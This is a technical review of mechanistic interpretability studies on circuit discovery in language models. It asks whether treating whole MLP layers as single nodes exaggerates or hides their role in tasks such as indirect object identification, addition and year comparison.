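Some of the excess may come from node size, since a layer's score adds up the scores of thousands of neurons. Li and Subramani also cannot rule out that gradient methods favor components with large activations. But the pattern does not depend on the averaging in EAP-IG or on the choice of output measure. An earlier version of their study, from May 2026, used plain first-order scores and the logit difference, and MLP layers made up 33% of the circuits in Llama-3.2-3B and 94% in Gemma 2 2B.

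### What do the selected layers contribute?

A high attribution score is only an estimate, so Li and Subramani also set the activations of each task circuit to zero and measured the loss of accuracy. Removing a large part of any model does damage, so they compared the result with the removal of a random set of nodes from outside the circuit, with the same number of heads and MLP layers. They define

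necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the full model.

Suppose a model answers 80% of the questions correctly, 60% without the random set and 20% without the circuit. The circuit's necessity is then 0.5. Component-level circuits from EAP-IG averaged a necessity of 0.56, and those from RelP only 0.11.

These averages are hard to interpret when a circuit contains most of the MLP layers. The EAP-IG circuit for addition in Gemma 2 2B consists of 24 of the 26 MLP layers, which leaves only two for the random set. Because the random set is so much smaller, the comparison exaggerates the circuit's importance. The RelP circuit for the same task has about 11 MLP layers, so the random set contains about 11 of the other 15. Removing that many layers probably ruins the model whichever ones they are, which could explain why RelP circuits look barely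 more necessary than random ones.

In a second test, Li and Subramani checked whether each circuit is specific to its task. They measured how much accuracy a task loses when they remove its own circuit, then subtracted the average loss when they instead remove the circuits of the other five tasks. They call this difference the specificity gap, and a large gap means that the circuit is specific to its task. They repeated the whole analysis with MLP neurons as nodes.

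| Nodes | Method | Necessity | Specificity gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and whole MLP layers | EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Heads and whole MLP layers | RelP | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 0.50 | 26.8 |

Component-level circuits are hardly specific to their tasks. In the May version of the experiments, removing the addition circuit from Llama-3.2-3B cut addition accuracy by 99%, and removing another task's circuit also cut it by 99% on average. Removing a neuron-level circuit damaged its own task much more than other tasks. Replacing activations with their mean over corrupted prompts, instead of with zero, gave similar results, with gaps between own-task and other-task damage of 1.6 and 6.9 points for components and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons.

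The main reason is that the component-level circuits for different tasks contain mostly the same MLP layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks share 17 nodes, 14 of which are MLP layers. Some of this overlap is unavoidable in a graph with so few MLP nodes. If two circuits in Gemma 2 2B each contain 23 of the 26 MLP layers, they must share at least 20, even if the two tasks have nothing in common.

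The comparison with neuron-level circuits is somewhat unfair to component-level circuits, because their ablations differ greatly in size. A component-level circuit in Gemma 2 2B can include nearly every MLP layer, while the average neuron-level circuit has 2,242 neurons, fewer than 1% of the model's 239,616. When an ablation destroys almost all of a model's accuracy, no other ablation can do much more damage, so a specificity gap cannot appear. The neuron-level search also excluded attention, so it cannot show how a circuit divides between attention and MLPs.

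A weakness of neuron-level circuits is that they vary from prompt to prompt. Li and Subramani measured this with reuse, the share of a prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task circuit, averaged over prompts. In Gemma 2 2B with EAP-IG, component-level circuits had 91% to 100% reuse on every task. For neuron-level circuits, the median reuse across models and tasks was about 4%.

The high reuse of component-level circuits is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it seems. Suppose a model uses one group of neurons in an MLP layer for one sum and a different group in the same layer for another. A graph of whole layers would show the same node for both sums, even though a graph of neurons would show no reuse. Li and Subramani's figures are consistent with this, but low reuse among neurons could also come from noisy scores, since ranking the neurons means estimating hundreds of thousands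 of small effects.

Li and Subramani then tried sparse autoencoder (SAE) features as a third kind of node in Gemma 2 2B. They used one SAE for the residual stream after each of the 26 layers, with 425,984 features in all. The results resembled those for neurons. The average specificity gap, as a percentage of the model's normal accuracy, was 28.3% for features, 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for components. Average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, and most of that difference came from addition. The feature circuits averaged 226 nodes, about a tenth the size of the neuron circuits.

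Two quite different fine-grained units gave specific circuits where whole layers did not, which suggests that the coarse nodes cause the lack of specificity. But the residual stream mixes the outputs of attention and MLP layers, so these features cannot show which kind of layer did a computation. The SAEs also missed part of the stream, from 6% of its variance after the first layer to 53% after layer 22. Li and Subramani held that part fixed, so their ablations could not remove anything in it.

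The choice of node can also change where in the model a circuit appears to be. With EAP-IG, the neuron-level circuit lay earlier than the component-level one in only three of the 30 combinations of model and task. Arora and colleagues found a related effect on grammatical agreement when they compared two ways to split an MLP layer. The highest-scoring entries of the MLP outputs were mostly in the model's last two layers, while the highest-scoring hidden neurons were spread more evenly across layers.

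### What happens when a search can remove layers, heads and neurons?

Li and Subramani analyzed components and neurons in separate searches. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) combined them in a single search in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery*, later retitled *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*. Their experiments are mainly on GPT-2 small.

About 55,000 trained masks each mix the clean and corrupted activations of one node. A node can be a whole attention layer, a whole MLP layer, a single head, an MLP neuron, or a single entry of the attention or MLP output. After training, each mask becomes either 0 or 1. If a whole layer's mask is 0, everything in that layer counts as removed.

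Haider and colleagues used three tasks, the first of which is IOI. In the second, the model continues a sentence such as "So Evan is a really great friend, isn't" with the pronoun that matches the name. In the third, greater-than, the model has to complete a sentence about a war that began in 1743 with a later year for its end.

Haider and colleagues compared their circuits with those from two methods that remove edges between heads and whole MLP layers. EAP ranks edges by first-order attribution scores. Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, trains a mask for every edge. In the first version of Haider and colleagues' paper, both methods dropped many heads, but EAP kept all 12 MLP layers on all three tasks, and Edge Pruning kept all 12 on IOI and greater-than. They could not run Edge Pruning on the pronoun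 task because of problems with its code.

The new method removed many MLP layers, but its results on the same model and tasks changed between the two versions of the paper:

| Share removed | IOI | Pronouns | Greater-than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layers, first version | 0% | 75% | 58.3% |
| Whole MLP layers, revised version | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Whole attention layers, first version | 66.7% | 58.3% | 58.3% |
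| Whole attention layers, revised version | 50% | 16.7% | 58.3% |
| Attention heads, first version | 85.4% | 74.3% | 80.6% |
| MLP neurons, first version | 33.4% | 96.4% | 87.6% |

In the revised version, the method removed nine of the 12 MLP layers but only two attention layers for the pronoun task. It removed equal numbers of each for IOI and slightly more attention layers for greater-than, so the three tasks do not consistently show that conventional graphs exaggerate the role of MLPs. In the first version, the method kept every MLP layer for IOI and removed eight attention layers. How many layers of each kind it removes evidently depends on details of the search as well as on the model.

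The revised version also covers larger models and lists the fate of each layer. Counting the layers that the method removed entirely gives these totals:

| Model | Task | Attention layers removed | MLP layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | IOI | 9 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Pronouns | 10 of 16 | 6 of 16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | IOI | 18 of 32 | 9 of 32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Pronouns | 24 of 32 | 13 of 32 |
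| GPT-2 XL | IOI | 19 of 48 | 14 of 48 |
| GPT-2 XL | Pronouns | 29 of 48 | 27 of 48 |
| GPT-2 XL | Greater-than | 44 of 48 | 24 of 48 |

The search could remove whole attention layers or whole MLP layers, and in all seven cases it removed more attention layers.

Most neurons in the remaining MLP layers could also be removed. The first version's circuit for the pronoun task kept three MLP layers, with 1,104 neurons in the first layer, 149 in the eighth and 80 in the twelfth. A conventional graph would show these layers as three identical nodes, although the first kept over a third of its neurons and the twelfth kept fewer than 3%. In the larger models, the method removed 81% to 93% of all MLP neurons on this task.

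### Is the comparison with edge methods fair?

Haider and colleagues' results suggest that conventional searches keep too many MLP layers. But the difference between 12 surviving layers and as few as three depends partly on how they counted the layers.

Haider and colleagues counted a node in a baseline circuit as removed only if the search had deleted every edge attached to it. In the usual graph of GPT-2 small, the sixth MLP layer has 78 incoming edges and 223 outgoing ones. If any of these 301 edges survives, the whole layer counts as part of the circuit. Such a layer may contribute nothing, because Bhaskar and colleagues replace the signal on a deleted edge with its value from the corrupted prompt. An MLP layer that has lost all its incoming edges therefore produces its corrupted output, and its remaining outgoing edges carry nothing that distinguishes the clean prompt from the corrupted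 one. For heads, Haider and colleagues used a stricter rule that depends on the head's value input, so their counts of surviving heads and surviving MLP layers measure slightly different things.

Edge Pruning also does little to encourage removing whole layers. Bhaskar and colleagues gave each node its own mask because training with edge masks alone had trouble reaching small circuits, but their sparsity penalty applies only to edges. Keeping an MLP layer with two edges therefore adds the same penalty as keeping two edges anywhere else. All 12 MLP layers may have remained in the circuit only because each had at least one useful edge.

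EAP is a poor guide for a different reason. Its circuits can fail to perform the task. On IOI, its circuit contained 116 heads and every MLP layer, yet scored the wrong name slightly higher than the right one. We can learn little about how the model performs the task from which nodes such a circuit includes.

The new method has its own arbitrary settings. In the first version, Haider and colleagues chose a separate penalty for each kind of node, scaled so that the penalties for keeping every node of that kind add up to a fixed total. The total was 0.1 for the MLP layers and 0.2 for the attention layers, compared with 3.0 for the heads and 5.0 for the MLP neurons. They chose low penalties for whole layers so that the search would not remove large parts of the model too readily. The revised version uses a single normalized penalty, which may be one reason its circuits differ.

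A smaller circuit is also less impressive if it reproduces the model less well. Haider and colleagues measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the circuit and the full model assign the same probability to every possible next token. In the first version, their IOI circuit had a divergence of 0.600, compared with 0.360 for Edge Pruning's, although both gave almost the same logit difference. Some of what the new method removed therefore affected the model's other predictions. On the greater-than task, their smaller circuit matched the model more closely than Edge Pruning's (0.006 against 0.039), so the objection does not apply to every task.

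Finally, a "removed" MLP layer in these experiments still supplies an activation, taken from a corrupted prompt that differs from the clean one in a few tokens. For the pronoun task, the corrupted prompt could be the same sentence with a name of the other gender. The layer would then still supply whatever the model needs from it to recognize a question about a friend and expect a pronoun. Removing nine MLP layers in this way shows only that the circuit can work without their information about the name. It may still need the rest of their output.

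The difference in ablation methods helps to reconcile the two studies. Li and Subramani's ablations removed far more information, because zeros carry none and an average over many prompts loses most of what is particular to each one. With that much removed, the MLP layers mattered for nearly everything. Haider and colleagues removed only the difference between two similar prompts, and many MLP layers were not needed for that difference.

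### Why do explanations still focus on heads?

Neither study supports the claim that whole-layer nodes make automated searches leave out MLPs, since the searches kept most MLP layers and sometimes all of them. Omitting MLPs is still a problem in analyses that never test them, but the cause there is the choice of which components to test.

There is much better support for the complaint that circuit analyses describe the heads and neglect the MLPs. A circuit that contains all 28 of a model's MLP layers doesn't explain how the model adds two numbers, and researchers who want an explanation naturally turn to the heads. For example, Li and Subramani's case study of the nodes shared by all six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B examines the three heads but none of the 14 MLP layers. From the last position in the prompt, one head directs 76% of its attention to the beginning-of-text token, which suggests that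 it mostly does nothing there. Another directs 74% to the body of the prompt, and on addition problems 34% of its attention goes to the digits. MLP layers can't be described this way because they have no attention patterns.

Attempts to make circuits more specific could bring back the selection problem. When Li and Subramani compared the circuits of two tasks, the shared nodes were mostly MLP layers, while the nodes found in only one circuit were more often heads. In the May version, removing the nodes that distinguished the addition circuit in Llama-3.2-3B from other circuits lowered accuracy by about 83 points on addition and about 18 points on other tasks. They suggest isolating such nodes by ranking components by how much more they matter for one task than for others.

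On a graph with whole-layer nodes, this ranking would tend to discard MLP layers because they score highly on every task. The remaining circuit would be mostly heads, so all task-specific computation would appear to happen in attention. The neuron-level results suggest that MLP layers also compute different things for different tasks. Apart from the two ARC tasks, any two tasks shared at most 19% of the neurons in their combined circuits, even though their component-level circuits contained many of the same MLP layers.

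## Does indirect object identification still look like an attention circuit when the MLPs are opened?

Indirect object identification (IOI) is the best-known behavior that researchers have explained with attention heads alone. This emphasis on attention comes partly from the task itself, because the names occur early in the sentence and the model must output one of them at the end. MLPs can't move information between positions, so no circuit for IOI could consist of MLPs alone, however finely a researcher divides them. But MLPs could still do much of the computation between transfers, by preparing the names before a head copies them or by changing one head's output before it reaches another.

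### The 26-head explanation

A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right answer is "Mary". Wang and colleagues built such prompts from 15 templates and random names, with the two names in either order. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small's logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the repeated name, and it was higher in 99.3% of prompts.

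A person could solve the task by noticing that John occurs twice, ruling John out and picking the remaining name. Wang and colleagues' circuit carries out the same steps. In the table, head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, with heads and layers numbered from zero.

| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name is a repeat |
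| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", find that token and send the same kind of signal |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last token, pick up the signal and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
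| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly take over when the name movers are missing |

The attention patterns fit these roles. From the last token, the S-inhibition heads direct 51% of their attention to the second "John" on average, and the name movers direct 59% of theirs to "Mary".

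Wang and colleagues also worked out what the S-inhibition heads pass on. One signal identifies the repeated name, and another marks the position where it first occurred. To separate the two, they replaced the outputs of these heads with outputs from altered prompts, in which one or both signals pointed to the wrong name. The resulting logit difference was close to

2.31p + 0.99t,

where p is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it is reversed, and t is 1, 0 or −1 if the name signal is correct, unrelated or reversed. With both signals correct, the formula gives 3.30, and the measured value was 3.55. With both reversed, it gives −3.30, and the measured value was −3.16. Position matters more than twice as much as the name itself.

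The explanation also predicts that a second mention of Mary will cause more wrong answers, because the model rules out whichever name occurs twice. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" did raise the share of wrong answers, from 0.7% to 23%. With an extra mention of John instead, as a control, the share was 0.4%.

These experiments are good evidence for the algorithm and for the heads' part in it, but they do not show that the heads work alone. Replacing the output of the S-inhibition heads shows what information they deliver, but any earlier part of the model could have helped compute that information. Wang and colleagues did not investigate how the induction heads produce the position signal. The extra mention of Mary would disrupt any mechanism that detects repeated names, including one that relied heavily on MLPs.

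### What happened without the MLPs?

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues knocked out each MLP layer in turn, replacing its output with its average over prompts with three unrelated names. Removing the first MLP reversed the sign of the logit difference, so the repeated name got the higher logit. Removing any one of the other 11 had little effect. Removing all 11 together lowered the logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1, about the same as removing the first alone.

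The average logit difference of −1.1 means that information about the names still reached the output but now favored the wrong one. The names in each prompt are random, so a model with no information about them would favor each equally often, and the average would be zero. One possible reason for the negative value is that John occurs twice, so heads that copy names indiscriminately would copy John more often.

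The joint knockout shows that the later MLPs are necessary as a group, at least under this kind of ablation. It cannot show which of them the model needs, because some may be redundant. It also cannot show whether any MLP computes something specific to IOI, since the later heads may depend on the MLPs only to put names into a usable form. Wang and colleagues did not compare IOI with another task, but knocking out 11 of 12 MLP layers would probably ruin many other behaviors too, as Li and Subramani's ablations did in larger models.

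The test of the circuit's faithfulness knocked out all heads outside the circuit but left every MLP running. The logit difference was still 87% of the full model's. If the test had removed the MLPs as well, the circuit would almost certainly have failed it.

One test of the name movers depended more directly on an MLP. To check that these heads copy names, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer, passed it through each head's value and output matrices, and converted the result to logits. The original name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of cases for each name mover, compared with under 20% for an average head. The heads clearly copy names, but in this test the first MLP layer had already processed the names they copied. This may be one reason why removing that layer does so much damage.

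### A search that could remove either kind of layer

Haider and colleagues searched over layers, heads and neurons, and they describe IOI very differently, as "dominated by MLP-based computation". Their evidence is the circuit they report for GPT-2 small in the revised version of their paper. The table compares it with the hand-built circuit, layer by layer.

| Layer | Heads kept (of 12) | MLP neurons kept (of 3,072) | Heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit |
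|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 2,120 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1,588 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 1,513 | 3 |
| 6 | 0 | 1,495 | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 8 | 0 | 1,454 | 2 |
| 9 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| 11 | 0 | 1,565 | 3 |

Haider and colleagues point to layers 1, 6, 8 and 11, where the search removed all the attention and kept much of the MLP. But layers 3, 7, 9 and 10 show the opposite pattern. Overall, the search kept similar shares of each component, 34 heads (24%) and 9,735 MLP neurons (26%), which does not suggest that MLPs dominate. An appendix describes the MLPs as active across nearly the model's full depth, although the search kept only six of the 12 MLP layers. The description would fit the circuit in the paper's first version, which kept every MLP layer for IOI.

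The circuit also matches the hand-built one poorly. The search removed entire attention layers containing eight of Wang and colleagues' 26 heads, including both previous token heads and two of the four S-inhibition heads. The circuit still picked the right name on 95.8% of prompts. Redundancy may partly explain this, since the duplicate token heads can signal a repeated name without the previous token heads.

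The search method may be another reason. It trains its masks partly to keep the right name's logit above the wrong name's by a set margin, which rewards any combination of parts that answers correctly, even one the full model does not rely on. The circuit's logit difference was 5.0, compared with 3.56 for the full model on Wang and colleagues' similar prompts. The parts the search found are sufficient for the task, but other sets may do equally well.

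The case for MLPs seems stronger in larger models. The next table gives the share of each kind of unit that remained in the IOI circuits, totaled from the paper's layer-by-layer results. An "attention entry" is a single number in an attention layer's output, the smallest unit of attention that the search could remove.

| Model | MLP layers kept | Heads kept | MLP neurons kept | Attention entries kept |
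|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 50% | 24% | 26% | 15% |
| GPT-2 XL | 71% | 22% | 27% | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 75% | 11% | 18% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72% | 9% | 20% | 6% |

In Llama 3.2 1B, the search kept three quarters of the MLP layers but only one in nine attention heads. Node size explains part of this gap, because an MLP layer counts as kept if even a fraction of its neurons survive. When both kinds of layer are divided as finely as the search allows, the ratio between the shares kept falls from almost seven to one to a little over two to one. In all four models, the search still kept a larger share of the MLP neurons than of the attention entries, by a factor of 1.7 to 3.3. Opening the layers therefore reduces the apparent role of MLPs in these circuits but does not remove it. These shares only count the units kept, and Haider and colleagues did not measure how much each kind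 contributed to the effect.

Haider and colleagues examined the 58 surviving heads in Llama 3.2 1B. Of these, 28 are in the last two layers, where many attend from the last token to the right name and raise its logit, as the name movers do in GPT-2 small. Others there lower the logit of the repeated name. The first eight layers have only two surviving heads, both in layer 2, but six of those layers keep part of their MLP. Plausibly, the early MLPs process each name at its own position and later heads move the results, but the study did not test what the MLP neurons do. Five random starting points for the masks gave nearly the same circuit, so the pattern is not an accident of one training run.

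### Does a graph of features give the same answer?

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 small using features as nodes instead of whole layers or heads. They replaced each MLP layer with a transcoder, which imitates the layer using a small number of active features, and used sparse autoencoders to split the attention outputs into features. Each transcoder and autoencoder started with 24,576 features.

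This makes one feature's effect on the next easy to calculate. For a given prompt, with the attention patterns held fixed, the value of each active feature is a weighted sum of the values of earlier features. Ge and colleagues worked backward from the logit of the correct name. They multiplied each feature's activation by the gradient of that logit. If the product fell below a threshold, they discarded the feature and anything that acted only through it. They then traced separately which features had led the important heads to attend where they did.

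They conclude that the feature circuits "closely agree" with the head-level one. The features that copy the answer come from name movers 9.6 and 9.9, and other groups of features correspond to the S-inhibition, induction and previous token heads. The match is good but not exact, since seven of the ten heads they list are in Wang and colleagues' circuit and three (7.6, 3.2 and 4.1) are not. Head 4.1 could be a misprint for 4.11.

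This is the best evidence that the attention circuit is not just a result of treating each MLP layer as one node, because Ge and colleagues' graph had many thousands of places where MLP computation could appear. But their comparison covers only the attention heads. They do not report how many of the important features belong to MLPs or how much of the answer's logit passes through those features. A circuit could contain all of Wang and colleagues' heads and still depend on dozens of MLP features between them.

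The method could also have missed some MLP computation. The transcoders for the 11 layers after the first explained only 73% to 86% of the variance in the MLP outputs. Ge and colleagues removed the unexplained part from their graph because they had no interpretation for it. If that part helps the model choose a name, their circuit would not show it. They also based their detailed description on only two prompts.

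In one of those two prompts, John comes before Mary in the opening clause, and in the other Mary comes first. The answer is Mary in both, and the same heads are important in both, but the features are quite different. When Mary comes second, a feature marks her as the name after "and", and later features direct the name movers to whatever has that mark. When Mary comes first, the model instead relies on a feature for a person or thing that seems central to the text. Wang and colleagues averaged over both orders, so their head-level circuit gives one description for what may be two mechanisms. Heads, like MLP layers, can therefore be too coarse as nodes.

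In the same paper, Ge and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small repeats the "M" of "WebM" when "Web" appears again. Head 5.1 attends to the earlier "M" and copies it. One feature in the first MLP layer, representing the token "M", supplied 35% of the activation of the feature that predicts the next letter. Seven more features, from the first attention layer and two other early MLP layers, supplied another 33%. Early MLP features for "Web" also helped the head attend to the right position. A diagram with only heads as nodes would attribute the whole effect to attention, although MLPs wrote much of what the head copied. The name movers may depend on MLPs in the same way, but Ge and colleagues give no such percentages for IOI.

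### Does the choice of method decide the answer?

Li and Subramani's results on IOI depend heavily on how they scored the nodes. In their smallest circuits, which drew on the top 1% of heads and whole MLP layers for each prompt, RelP selected only heads in all five models. With EAP-IG, MLP layers made up 60% to 91% of the circuit in the three non-Gemma models. Its circuit for Gemma 2 2B contained no heads, and in the instruction-tuned Gemma no node appeared often enough to form a circuit.

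The RelP result deserves some weight because the method does not select heads for every task. In the same five models where its most important nodes for IOI were heads, its smallest circuits for addition contained only MLP layers in four models and mostly MLP layers in the fifth. EAP-IG separated the tasks much less well. In the Gemma models, its larger circuits for IOI and Boolean logic were identical, although the two tasks have little in common. However, the RelP comparison rests on very few nodes, since its smallest circuits for IOI have only two to five each. At the top 10%, MLP layers make up 19% to 40% of its circuits.

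Li and Subramani's neuron-level result seems even more favorable to attention. When they ablated the MLP neurons in the IOI circuit, the models answered correctly as often as before. Ablating the neuron-level circuit clearly reduced accuracy on every other task except Boolean logic. Taken at face value, this would mean that the models do not need their highest-scoring MLP neurons for IOI.

But the ablation removed only neurons that scored highly on at least half of the prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, each prompt's circuit contains about 24,000 neurons, while the shared circuit for IOI contains about 1,800. Even if every shared neuron were important on a given prompt, the ablation would have left more than 90% of that prompt's top neurons intact. The shared circuit could easily be missing neurons that help process particular names, because the names change from prompt to prompt. Neurons that respond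 to "Mary", for example, would not score highly on a prompt about Bilbo and Frodo.

Li and Subramani found signs of this problem when they used sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B. Ablating the 256 features shared across IOI prompts left accuracy at 100%. But ablating each prompt's own top features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats, which reduces its probability by a factor of more than 160,000. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between prompts.

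Removing features chosen for their effect on this probability should lower it sharply, and Li and Subramani do not report a matched random ablation for this test. The experiment explains why removing a shared circuit can leave IOI unaffected, but it does not show that MLPs select the name, because the features come from the residual stream. A direct test would ablate the MLP neurons identified for each prompt and compare the damage with that from ablating a random set of the same size.

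### When a direction inside an MLP only appears to matter

Finer analysis can also exaggerate an MLP's role. Some researchers patch a direction in the space of hidden activations rather than a whole layer or a single neuron. Such a direction can combine all 3,072 neurons of a layer. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) used IOI to show how patching a direction can mislead.

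Write h for the layer's hidden activations on the current prompt, h′ for those on another prompt, and v for a direction of length 1. Patching along v changes h to

h + ((h′ − h) · v)v.

Suppose that v is an equal mixture of two perpendicular directions, d and e, so that v = (d + e)/√2. The activation along d differs between the prompts, but the output matrix maps d to zero, so this difference cannot affect the rest of the model. The activation along e can affect the rest of the model, but it is the same on both prompts. If the activation along d is higher by 4 on the other prompt, patching along v adds 2d + 2e to the hidden activations, and the 2e changes the layer's output. Patching along d or e alone would not change the output. Patching along v does so only because it turns a difference along d into a change along e, where the two prompts do not differ.

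In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer's output matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so it must ignore at least 2,304 independent directions. Makelov, Lange and Nanda trained a direction in MLP layer 8, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, to carry information about the position of the names. Patching this direction clearly changed the model's answers, although patching the whole layer had almost no effect. Most of the direction's influence disappeared when they removed the part that the output matrix ignores. They concluded that patching the direction gave a false impression of how the model solves the task.

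Wu and colleagues (2024) objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations most researchers would find reasonable. They attributed the examples found in practice to how Makelov, Lange and Nanda trained and evaluated their directions.

The objection has some force when applied to node size. If two neurons in a layer cancel each other out, patching one changes the output while patching the whole layer does not. This is the same mismatch between a part and the whole, yet each neuron does change between the prompts and affect what follows. A null result for the whole layer therefore cannot prove that a direction inside it is an illusion. Makelov, Lange and Nanda's case was convincing because they also tested removing the ignored part.

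Haider and colleagues' circuit keeps 1,454 neurons in the same layer, MLP 8. Their search replaces neurons' activations with their values on another prompt and does not train new directions, so it avoids the construction with d and e. But it chooses thousands of neurons together to produce the right answer, and some selections could push the layer's output to values it never takes on either prompt. Patching only the selected neurons, and then the whole layer, on prompts the search had not used would help show whether layer 8 really contributes.

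### How far does the attention explanation hold?

The head-level circuit has held up under finer analysis as an explanation of how information moves between positions. Heads that find the right name and copy it to the end appear in Wang and colleagues' interventions, in Ge and colleagues' feature graph and among the surviving heads in Llama 3.2 1B. The smallest RelP circuits are also consistent with a leading role for attention.

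The attention circuit leaves out MLP layers that the model needs. The knockouts show that the first MLP layer is necessary and that the later ones are necessary as a group. Wang and colleagues revealed this omission by removing several whole layers together, and treating each layer as one node did not cause it. However, a search that tested one MLP layer at a time would probably have discarded all but the first.

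Wang and colleagues let the MLPs recompute during path patching, so their results don't show how much of each head's effect depends on the MLPs. Finding out would require repeating the measurements with the MLPs held fixed. The S-inhibition heads are the obvious place to start, because MLP layers 7 and 8 lie between head 7.9 and the name movers in layer 9, and either could strengthen or change the signal.

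The greatest weakness of these studies is that none explains what an MLP neuron does in IOI. Haider and colleagues counted the neurons in their circuits, Li and Subramani removed the ones that many prompts share, and Ge and colleagues replaced the MLP layers with features. The early MLPs may only turn each name into a form that attention heads can copy, in which case the attention explanation would largely hold. If later neurons help detect the repeated name or mark its position, MLPs would carry out part of the algorithm.

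## What did opening the MLPs show for number comparison and arithmetic?

In indirect object identification, an attention head can copy the answer from the prompt, but a model that compares or adds numbers usually has to produce a number that isn't there. On such tasks, even researchers who used heads and whole MLP layers as nodes concluded that attention retrieves the numbers and MLPs do the calculation, so treating each MLP layer as one node does not always make attention look dominant. Later work split the same layers into neurons or features, which mostly confirmed where the calculation happens and gave the first account of how it works.

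### Which parts of GPT-2 small compare years?

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien prompted GPT-2 small with sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit number above 32 is a sensible continuation. Their measure, the probability difference, is the total probability of all years after the start year minus the total probability of all the others. GPT-2 small averaged 81.7% over 10,000 sentences.

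Their corrupted sentences change the last two digits of the start year to 01. A part of the model that would normally favor years after 32 then favors years after 01, including the wrong answers from 02 to 32. They used path patching to test the direct route from each of the 144 heads and 12 MLP layers to the logits. The largest effects came from MLPs 8 to 11 (counting from zero) and head 9.1. They then worked backward to find the heads those MLPs depend on. Heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11 act through MLP 8, and head 9.1 acts through MLP 9.

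They multiplied each part's output by the unembedding matrix, a method called the logit lens, to see which logits it raises or lowers. The heads attend to the start year and mostly raise the logit of that year itself, such as "32", rather than the logits of the years after it. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the years after the start year. MLP 11 raises roughly the first 50 of them, which may reflect how long wars and similar events tend to last. The output of MLP 8 shows no such comparison, and it affects the prediction mostly through the later MLPs. The table shows how far performance dropped when they corrupted only one kind of route.

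| Layer | Direct route to the logits | Routes through later MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | 14% | 39% |
| MLP 9 | 28% | 32% |
| MLP 10 | 56% | 16% |

MLP 11 is the last layer and can act only directly.

To test the circuit, Hanna, Liu and Variengien ran the normal sentence through the circuit's connections and the corrupted sentence through all the others. The probability difference was 72.7%, which they put at 89.5% of the full model's performance. When they swapped the two sentences, the difference fell to −36.6%, meaning the model favored wrong years. The circuit also works for some related prompts, recovering 88.9% of performance on sentences about a price that "ranges from" one amount to another.

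At the position of the start year, MLPs 0 to 3 and heads 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 prepare the year information that the later heads copy. A larger circuit with these parts scored 71.5%, almost as high as the earlier circuit. The larger circuit therefore has MLPs both before and after the attention step, and it includes eight of the 12 MLP layers.

### What did the neurons in MLP 10 add?

The component-level circuit identifies MLP 10 as a layer that compares years but does not show how. Hanna, Liu and Variengien therefore path patched the direct route from each of MLP 10's 3,072 neurons to the logits. For most neurons, this had almost no effect on task performance.

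No single neuron could do the comparison. A neuron always adds the same output column to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, so it raises and lowers the same years in the same proportions. The comparison requires a pattern that changes with the prompt, stepping at 32 for one start year and at 60 for another.

Several neurons together can produce a step that moves with the start year. Suppose one neuron fires for start years from 30 on and boosts all years after 30, and a second does the same for 60. If the start year is 45, only the first neuron fires, so the step is at 30. If it is 70, both fire, and the years after 60 get the largest boost. Two neurons give only a rough comparison, since a start year of 45 also boosts 31 to 45, but more neurons with other thresholds would make it more precise.

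The real neurons are less regular than these two. One of the ten most important neurons raises later years whatever the start year. Another lowers all years when the start year is near the end of the century and few correct answers remain. Together, the ten produce an imperfect version of greater-than, and the top 100 or 200 produce a sharper one.

These results explain how the neurons' outputs combine but not how each neuron comes to fire for the right start years. Removing the directions that order the MLPs' inputs by start year barely changed performance, though this ordering had looked like a natural basis for a comparison. Removing all the year information a linear method could extract from the heads' outputs lowered the probability difference only to 64.7%.

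GPT-2 small's mistakes suggest that the circuit does not perform a general comparison. When a prompt gives the year an event ended and the model must fill in the year it started, the model uses the same circuit and names a later year instead of an earlier one. The paper places the mechanism somewhere between memorized answers and a general ability to compare numbers.

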